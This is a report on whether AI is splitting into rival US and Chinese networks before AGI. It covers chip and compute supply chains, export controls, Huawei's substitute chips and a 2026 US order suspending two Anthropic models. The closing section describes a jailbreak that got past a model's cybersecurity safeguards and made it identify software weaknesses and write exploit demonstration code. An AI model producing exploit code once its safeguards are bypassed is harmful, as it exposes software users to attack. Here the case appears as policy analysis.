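# Separate national AI networks before AGI: how a split between the United States, China and Russia would affect who controls AGI and how fast it spreads

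## The argument that AI will split into national networks before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A national AI network is everything a state needs to run AI without relying on its rivals: chips, data centres, models, data, researchers and rules. The forecast is that the United States, China and perhaps Russia will divide AI into separate networks before anyone builds AGI, and that the borders between those networks will then determine which state controls AGI and how long the others must wait for it.

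The forecast has no recognised founding text. It combines ideas from writing about the break-up of the internet, essays on "AI nationalism" that began to appear in 2018, and newer work on a race between states to reach AGI. The closest thing to a single source is a passage in Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* (2024), reproduced on the website Zen Book Club. Harari imagines a "Silicon Curtain" between rival digital empires, each with its own computer network, so that a Qatari might live inside an Iranian or Russian network and a Tongan inside a Chinese one. In that passage, however, the empires drift apart because each regime makes its own decisions about problems such as keeping AI aligned with human goals, not because of a race to AGI.

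### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: States see AI as a source of economic and military power.

Premise 2: Each state fears depending on its rivals for AI.

Premise 3: Each state therefore builds its own AI stack (the layers of technology AI depends on), or restricts other states' access to the one it has.

Premise 4: AGI arrives inside one of the resulting networks.

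Conclusion: The borders between the networks decide who controls AGI and how fast it spreads.

Hardly anyone disputes that states see AI as a source of power. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which predicts that whoever builds the biggest ecosystem of AI firms and products will set the world's standards for the technology and "reap broad economic and military benefits". In Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes growing agreement in Washington and Beijing that success in AI could be the dominant factor in the contest between the two countries.

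Governments' fear of dependence is also an observation, although its cause is debatable. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, count export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to foreigners, among the things that have taught governments what a cut-off would mean. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly essay on the same fragmentation, instead attributes it to states' efforts to confront a handful of private firms that dominate advanced chips, computing power and the leading models. If that is right, rivalry between states is only part of the cause, and the argument's conclusion needs more care than it usually gets. An AGI built in California would belong first to a company, and the American government would still have to obtain control of it, which a split from China's networks would not provide.

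The claim that fear will lead states to build separate AI stacks is partly observation and partly forecast. States are certainly building their own AI capacity. Chan's (2026) *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes a full-stack Chinese effort that begins with chips and computing infrastructure. It is unclear whether such efforts will produce networks that can run alone. Tanner and colleagues judge a complete national stack infeasible for almost any country, because a few suppliers in different places control choke points in minerals, chips and much else. They rate China a leader in every layer, and the United States a leader in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals, but a country can lead in a layer without being self-sufficient in it. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*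 still lists limited access to advanced chips among China's vulnerabilities.

It is also unclear how many networks there would be. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) concludes that only the United States and China can approach control of the full stack. It calls the position of everyone else the "N-2 problem", because all but two of the world's N states depend on one or both of the leaders. On this view Russia is one of the dependent states, so there may be only two national networks, with Russia as a client. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, instead sees a drift towards a multipolar AI industry, as fear of dependence pushes enough middle-sized countries to build AI themselves, but it admits that this trajectory is speculative.

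The claim that AGI will arrive inside one of these networks is a forecast that depends on several others: that AGI is feasible, that it comes after the networks split and before any reconciliation, and that one network gets there first by a useful margin. It would also be hard to say when AGI had arrived. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition of AGI. Its editors found that most of the contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with a degree of autonomy. Each of these features is a matter of degree, so two networks could pass different parts of the threshold in different months, and the states involved might not know how far their rivals had got. Sarah Kreps, one of the contributors, uses the term "pre-AGI zone" for the period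 in which states are deeply uncertain about what their rivals can do.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because "builds or fences off" covers two different acts. A state that builds a stack adds a supplier. A border appears only when a state stops things from crossing, and it affects the spread of AGI only if it stops them at the layer through which AGI would travel. The argument therefore also needs the premise that borders hold at that layer, which its sources seldom state. Most of the uncertainty about the subject concerns this premise, and judging it requires knowing what the layers are.

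### One model, from the chip factory to the user

The AI stack, in its simplest form, consists of chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres, models and applications, though García-Herrero and Dutta count eleven layers. One example of how these parts connect is a model of the kind that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gives away.

The supply chain for AI computing power starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The world relies on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced of these machines. Factories use lithography machines to make AI chips designed by firms such as Nvidia, the American market leader, or Huawei, its main Chinese challenger. Other companies then install thousands of the chips in data centres, where they supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

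A layer of software connects AI programs to the chips they run on. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) explains that most developers write in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and that Nvidia's CUDA software makes these programs run efficiently on Nvidia's chips. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN, and a plug-in that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on its processors. DeepSeek has designed its models to run on both companies' chips.

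Training then turns compute into a model. The program works through an enormous body of text, making small adjustments to a very long list of numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes their weights. A hospital in Singapore can download them, load them onto rented Nvidia chips, and build an application that answers a doctor's questions. DeepSeek plays no part in running that application and cannot take the weights back.

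A laboratory can also keep its model's weights private and sell the model's answers over the internet. It can then cut customers off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when an American order led it to withdraw two of its models worldwide. But a competitor can collect many of the answers and train its own model on them. This technique, known as distillation, transfers some of the stronger model's ability to the weaker one without access to the weights.

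Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, and a lithography machine is even harder to hide. Model weights and distillation are harder to control, because weights are a file and distillation trains one model on ordinary text produced by another.

### Separation and duplication

Governments usually say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can develop or run under its own control. Tanner and colleagues treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, well short of complete self-sufficiency. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty", and its examples show how loosely the word "sovereign" is used. India has its own language models and a public computing scheme but relies on American companies for much of its cloud computing and its chips. The Chinese firm Zhipu markets "sovereign" packages to foreign governments, which host the system on their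 own soil but still depend on Chinese technology.

No country has a fully separate AI network. Under full separation, nothing important would cross the border in either direction. Each country would make its own equipment and chips, train its own models, keep its weights and researchers at home, and be able to keep going without the others.

Partial separation, in which some layers close and others stay open, best describes the present. Bruegel reports that Nvidia has largely conceded the Chinese chip market to Huawei. Yet DeepSeek's models run on both firms' chips, and both firms help govern PyTorch. The Policy Center for the New South warns that diverging rules on privacy and censorship could produce different, even contradictory, bodies of data, and in time models that contradict one another. Partial separation also leaves room for intermediaries. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen,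 Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that economies that keep trade and technology links with several partners could do better than they would with no fragmentation at all.

Duplication is a separate case, in which a state builds its own version of something while goods and knowledge still cross the border at that layer. France, for example, has a national model developer, Mistral, which is building data centres in partnership with Nvidia. This gives France another supplier and perhaps some bargaining power, but it does not stop models or chips from entering or leaving the country.

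Much of the evidence offered for separation is evidence that countries are duplicating each other's work. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a survey of industrial policies in several countries, found that those policies had largely reinforced the notion that AI matters and deserves government strategies and money. The number of national strategies or models is a measure of that enthusiasm, but it is very little evidence of whether a capability that appears in one country can reach another.

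### What the internet's split showed

People worried about technology breaking up along borders well before modern AI. In the late 1990s, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote of "cyberbalkanization", in which internet users would sort themselves into narrow groups. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, coined "splinternet" in 2001 for the parallel, privately run internets he hoped to see. Later writers used the word as a warning, increasingly about governments.

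Governments have put up borders on the internet. Tanner and colleagues recount how China's blocking system, the Great Firewall, and its restrictions on service providers drove out Google and Yahoo. Russia's Sovereign Internet Law of 2019 gave its government the power to cut the country off from the rest of the internet, with a national version of the domain name system, which matches web names to machines. China has benefited from its independence. When a faulty security update crippled computers around the world on 19 July 2024, China escaped largely unscathed because it had replaced foreign cloud providers with Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

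However, only the internet's services and content split. China filters the global internet rather than running a closed national one. The common protocols underneath survived because a communications network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, and a state that left would lose that reach.

How far this applies to AI depends on the layer. A data centre in Shanghai loses nothing when one in Texas uses a different make of chip, so the force that held the internet's base together is largely absent from AI hardware, but it is present in the software. Bruegel describes a self-reinforcing cycle around CUDA, in which developers write for the most widely used chips, which leads more people to buy those chips. At present that cycle draws Chinese developers towards American technology. Bruegel regards it as an open question whether Huawei can start a comparable cycle in China. If it can,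 the same force would keep the Chinese and American systems separate.

### From AI nationalism to the AGI race

Writers applied the language of a cold war to technology in general before they applied it to AI. In *Risk 3*, part of a January 2018 forecast by the consultancy Eurasia Group, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) announced a "global tech cold war" between the United States and China. They described a race for breakthroughs in AI and supercomputing, a struggle over whose products other countries would buy, and a "fragmentation of the tech commons" as China, Russia and others tried to rely less on Western hardware and software. They expected the winner of the race to dominate, perhaps for decades, but did not mention AGI.

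In June of the same year, the investor Ian Hogarth's *AI Nationalism* focused on AI itself. Hogarth argued that machine learning would disrupt economies, warfare and the pace of science so much that governments would have to act. He listed their options roughly from most to least common, from funding research to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies, and predicted that governments would move towards the more drastic ones. He also credited protectionism with making China the only country whose AI companies could rival America's. The Russian International Affairs Council commentary *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* also treats 2018 as the turning point, when politicians and soldiers took the subject over from people worried about driverless cars.

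Parts of Hogarth's essay still hold up. García-Herrero and Dutta report that in January 2026 Chinese authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup of Chinese origin, which is the kind of intervention he had in mind. His remarks on compute are out of date. The leading companies were then spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and he thought that Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom or Canada could in theory compete with them directly. Chatham House puts investment by the large American cloud companies at over $300 billion for 2025 alone.

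Hogarth expected an arms race to bring AGI sooner, but he did not expect sealed national networks. He pointed out that talent and capital were global, and he hoped nationalism would be a phase on the way to treating AI as a global public good. His essay includes the motives for a split and some of the barriers between countries, but not the idea that AGI ends the race and that everything depends on which country it is built in.

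That thought came from the AGI-race literature. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, people in American policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological edge large enough to dominate all rivals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the American chip controls of October 2022 to the fear that China would reach AGI first. By 2025 the nuclear comparison was common. *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the elaborate American-led system of treaties, verification and export controls that followed the bomb, and observes that AI is arriving in a much more disordered world.

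The comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. The Soviet Union built its bomb behind one of the century's hardest borders, and that border gave the United States a lead of only four years. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, goes further and questions whether the first state to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage at all. The literature on the AI race is mostly about who will be first, while older writing on the internet was about what could still pass between countries after they had divided. The argument about national AI networks needs to address both questions.

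### García-Herrero's hypothesis

By September 2026, rival coalitions had formed around the United States (Pax Silica) and China (WAICO). That month, Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued in Caixin Global that a division can last in some layers of AI but not in others.

She argues that hardware can divide along national lines in a way that models cannot. Advanced chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need are physical goods that officials can count and stop. But people all over the world already run Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and no government can recall a published file. Distillation leaves so little trace that a ban on it would be very hard to enforce. She therefore expects two hardware systems, with models still spreading between them. She thinks this would leave both sides with duplicated costs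 and give neither the security it wanted. The internet followed the opposite pattern, with services dividing while the underlying network stayed whole.

If she is right, borders would have little effect on which states eventually have AGI, but they would affect how much of it each state could run, because running a model takes chips as well as weights. A state that obtained the weights of an AGI but had little compute could run only a few copies, slowly, while its rival ran millions. CSET puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which suggests how large the gap in usable AGI could be.

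García-Herrero's case rests on the models of 2026, however. A published model almost certainly cannot be recalled, but extending the case to AGI also means assuming that laboratories will keep publishing their best models as they approach it, which is a guess about the choices of a few companies and the governments above them. Hogarth already thought it likely that some research would "go dark". *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, finds that open models have consistently closed the gap with the frontier within months, and calls this the great equaliser "for now". China has a diplomatic reason to keep publishing, since WAICO, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026), draws on Chinese open-weight models to present itself as the champion of accessible AI. It is hard to say whether that reason would outweigh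 the military value of an AGI. Distillation is also limited because it needs answers to copy, and a government that kept an AGI for a few hundred cleared officials would offer its rivals very few.

The hardware half of the hypothesis could also fail. García-Herrero allows that China may master advanced lithography. The two hardware systems would then be more separate than ever, but the United States would have lost its means of limiting China's compute. The hardware border would also stop limiting China's compute if China matched American compute with smuggled chips. And if the leading laboratories withhold their weights and shut out foreign users before AGI arrives, the border around models, which she thinks cannot hold, may last long enough to matter.

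## How the supply of AI chips and computing power is being divided

No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Nvidia designs its chips in California, a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and China refines many of the minerals the industry needs. Each step gives some government the power to cut others off. Since 2022 the United States has used that power to keep the best chips from China, and China has been building its own supply chain. China cannot yet replace the chips it has lost access to, though the United States still depends on other countries at nearly every step.

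### Who can cut off whom

China's strongest position in the AI supply chain is in raw materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares China with the United States and its main allies at each layer of the AI stack, finds that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical materials. It also controls about 79% of the world's production of germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that data centres use in huge quantities. In 2023 Beijing restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls. In October 2025 it announced that companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to trade magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the measure for a year as part of a trade truce. American chip factories also get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according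 to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open, so China's leverage will probably last for the rest of the decade.

The United States and its allies have the advantage in lithography machines and other chipmaking tools. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. Their tools need regular servicing and spare parts, so the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could gradually disable Chinese factories by withholding them. Over the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales at China's five largest toolmakers grew by an average of 36% a year, while the five largest foreign firms' sales in China shrank by 3% a year. But Naura, the most successful Chinese toolmaker, makes almost every kind of chipmaking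 tool except lithography machines. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

Chip manufacturing depends on Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity in processes finer than 7 nanometres (a label for a generation of chipmaking) as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres. Since 2020 the United States has increasingly shut Chinese AI chip designers out of foreign factories such as TSMC's, but the United States could not easily do without TSMC either. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production already limits how fast American companies can add compute. A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both countries, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

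Foreign governments currently constrain China's production of AI chips most by restricting its access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. American export controls now ban sales of HBM to China, and China's own leading supplier, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Before the ban took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026.

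The United States has used its power most openly over finished AI chips, called accelerators, by deciding which ones Nvidia may sell and to whom. China has no equivalent chip to withhold. Huawei has reportedly tried to export small numbers of its Ascend accelerators to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash.

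Data centres are the last step, where a government can cut off customers who rent computing time from abroad. China's advantage here is electricity. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the projected American capacity. Huawei's 2025 system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, so this would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match American compute if China had enough chips to fill the data centres.

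Rhodium Group concludes that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack. American strength in chips comes from firms in several countries working together, which gives Washington a reason to keep its allies together, as it is trying to do through Pax Silica.

### American controls since 2022

The United States imposed its first broad restrictions on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* records that the Biden administration expanded them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The controls were partly meant to help the United States reach AGI first. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap, with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships as the other.

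In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of country. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it later loosened its policy towards China. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running models. From 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials considered such exports case by case instead of presuming refusal. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the chips had to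 pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Meanwhile Chinese companies could get round the border without buying anything. Since November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, a company with its headquarters in China has needed an American licence to receive advanced chips even at a site in another country. But it could generally rent chips that somebody else owned. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign compute that China would use remotely in 2026 at 1 million H100-equivalents, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.)

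The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rented compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across connected buildings. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the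 rule covers any cluster large enough for that work and many much smaller ones.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future restrictions. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear they could be diverted to China, but exempts qualifying American companies operating there. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

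The same rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for AI model weights. The United States therefore tightened controls on computing power on the same day it dropped them for models, which is roughly the split between layers that García-Herrero predicted.

How well the new border works will depend on enforcement, which has a poor record. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts how the Commerce Department reportedly stalled for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia on 23 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, directed and wrote the new rule.

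### Nvidia's sales to China and the defence bill

Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to China, even those it has permission to sell. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter to 25 October but had no current plans to ship more, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

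Beijing may be a cause as well as Washington. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points to Chinese restrictions on using imported American AI chips in critical infrastructure and expects Beijing to keep creating demand for Huawei this way. The $2.4 billion shows that many Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's chips when both governments let them buy. It is hard to say who closed this channel or who could reopen it, because Beijing has been discouraging purchases, Washington has been changing its rules and Nvidia is under political pressure at home.

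Congress may go further through the annual defence bill. In August, lawmakers were considering including the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted equipment in Chinese chip factories and to stop selling spare parts for it. This would hit the older machines that China's domestic production depends on. Rhodium Group warns that China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that toolmakers need. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing tighter chip controls for the bill.

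### Huawei's substitute

On paper, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by April 2026, according to Epoch AI. This reflects Nvidia's absence more than Huawei's strength. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its Ascend 950 has a peak speed of 2 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) in a low-precision format common in AI, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's estimated output for the year equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

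Even that 4% depends on imports. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume, which limits them mostly to the early stage of answering a query, when the model reads its input. The remaining roughly 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

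As China makes more memory, processors will replace memory as the main limit on its AI computing power. SMIC can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist to 2030. Huawei compensates by putting more silicon into each package and connecting far more chips to each other. It plans to ship a system this year that links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, Huawei's chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so the system's performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

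Software has been a weakness of Chinese AI chips. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. There have been signs of improvement since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this case as part of its discussion of how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive declared in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but production figures do not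 support that claim. China may well be able to train a strong model on domestic chips, but it cannot make enough of them to replace Nvidia's.

Satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provide a physical check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to count and measure the cooling units on the buildings, then calculated how much heat the buildings could shed and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips had probably filled the racks. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the compute of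 the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has today.

### How much compute each country has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute the world has acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures are based on customs records and domestic production data. The familiar shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from Epoch AI estimates made in spring 2025, which covered only part of the world's computing clusters. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The report also gives China a higher share, 18%, when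 counting chips instead of computing power, because so many of China's chips are weak.

These figures show where chips are, not who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Customs records are also doubtful evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes cloud compute abroad.

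If strictly enforced, the November rule would take away the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were due to rent abroad in 2026, which is more than Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, is likely to produce that year. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the rented compute would increase that total by half.

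### Whether the controls slow China or hasten its independence

Supporters of the controls think that they slow China down. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese developers have repeatedly called compute a core constraint. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas chips. If each release still brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress about half as fast. It would slow down less if it fitted more improvement into each release, or if licences and smuggling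 left it with some foreign compute. This is also one company's expectation, and a laboratory with more chips inside China could be affected less.

US export controls have limited China's supply of chips much more than the capability of its models. Rhodium Group finds that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as their Chinese counterparts in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, yet Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap in model capability. Better algorithms explain some of this, but so do smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models. Because the controls have been leaky, the years since 2022 do not show what tight ones would do.

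Critics such as Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance and lose the chance to keep it dependent on American technology. The growth of China's toolmakers fits this view. The controls also move more work onto Huawei's chips, and each large customer helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software. But Beijing wanted independence even without the controls. In 2015 China relied entirely on foreign suppliers for memory, and within a decade its own makers were competing internationally in conventional memory. Most of that decade came before the controls of 2022. Beijing also limits purchases of American chips even when Washington allows them, so it would be unlikely to give up on Huawei in return for more.

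The two views are compatible, since controls could slow China at first and strengthen it later. Rhodium Group estimates what the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, would be in two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales.

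| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Whether China's chip industry grows slowly or quickly, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030 than supervised rental does. Critics argue that the choice of policy itself affects how fast the industry grows. If they are entirely right, and strict controls turn slow growth into quick growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under supervised rental with slow growth. The United States would have had a much larger advantage in 2027, but by 2030 it would face a Chinese chip industry that it could no longer easily cut off.

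Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that China is unlikely to end its dependence on foreign AI chips by 2030. Even if China increased its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) eighteenfold, Huawei would make only the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. US export controls will therefore probably slow China for the rest of this decade if officials enforce them, and any independence they hasten would come mostly in the 2030s. The United States could still ration China's computing power if AGI were built before then, but might not be able to if it were built later.

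## How governments restrict access to AI models, data and researchers

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments extended their restrictions from chips and minerals to AI models. For eighteen days in June, the United States barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. China has drafted rules that would let foreigners keep using its most advanced models over the internet but require companies to get permission before moving the technology itself abroad. Neither government yet has a standing rule in force that keeps a leading model within the country.

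### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who were to use it to defend software against attack.

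Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

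The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got the model to point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

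Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a laboratory in China.

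The government eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain named organisations. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

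As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes harmless coding requests to be refused more often. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

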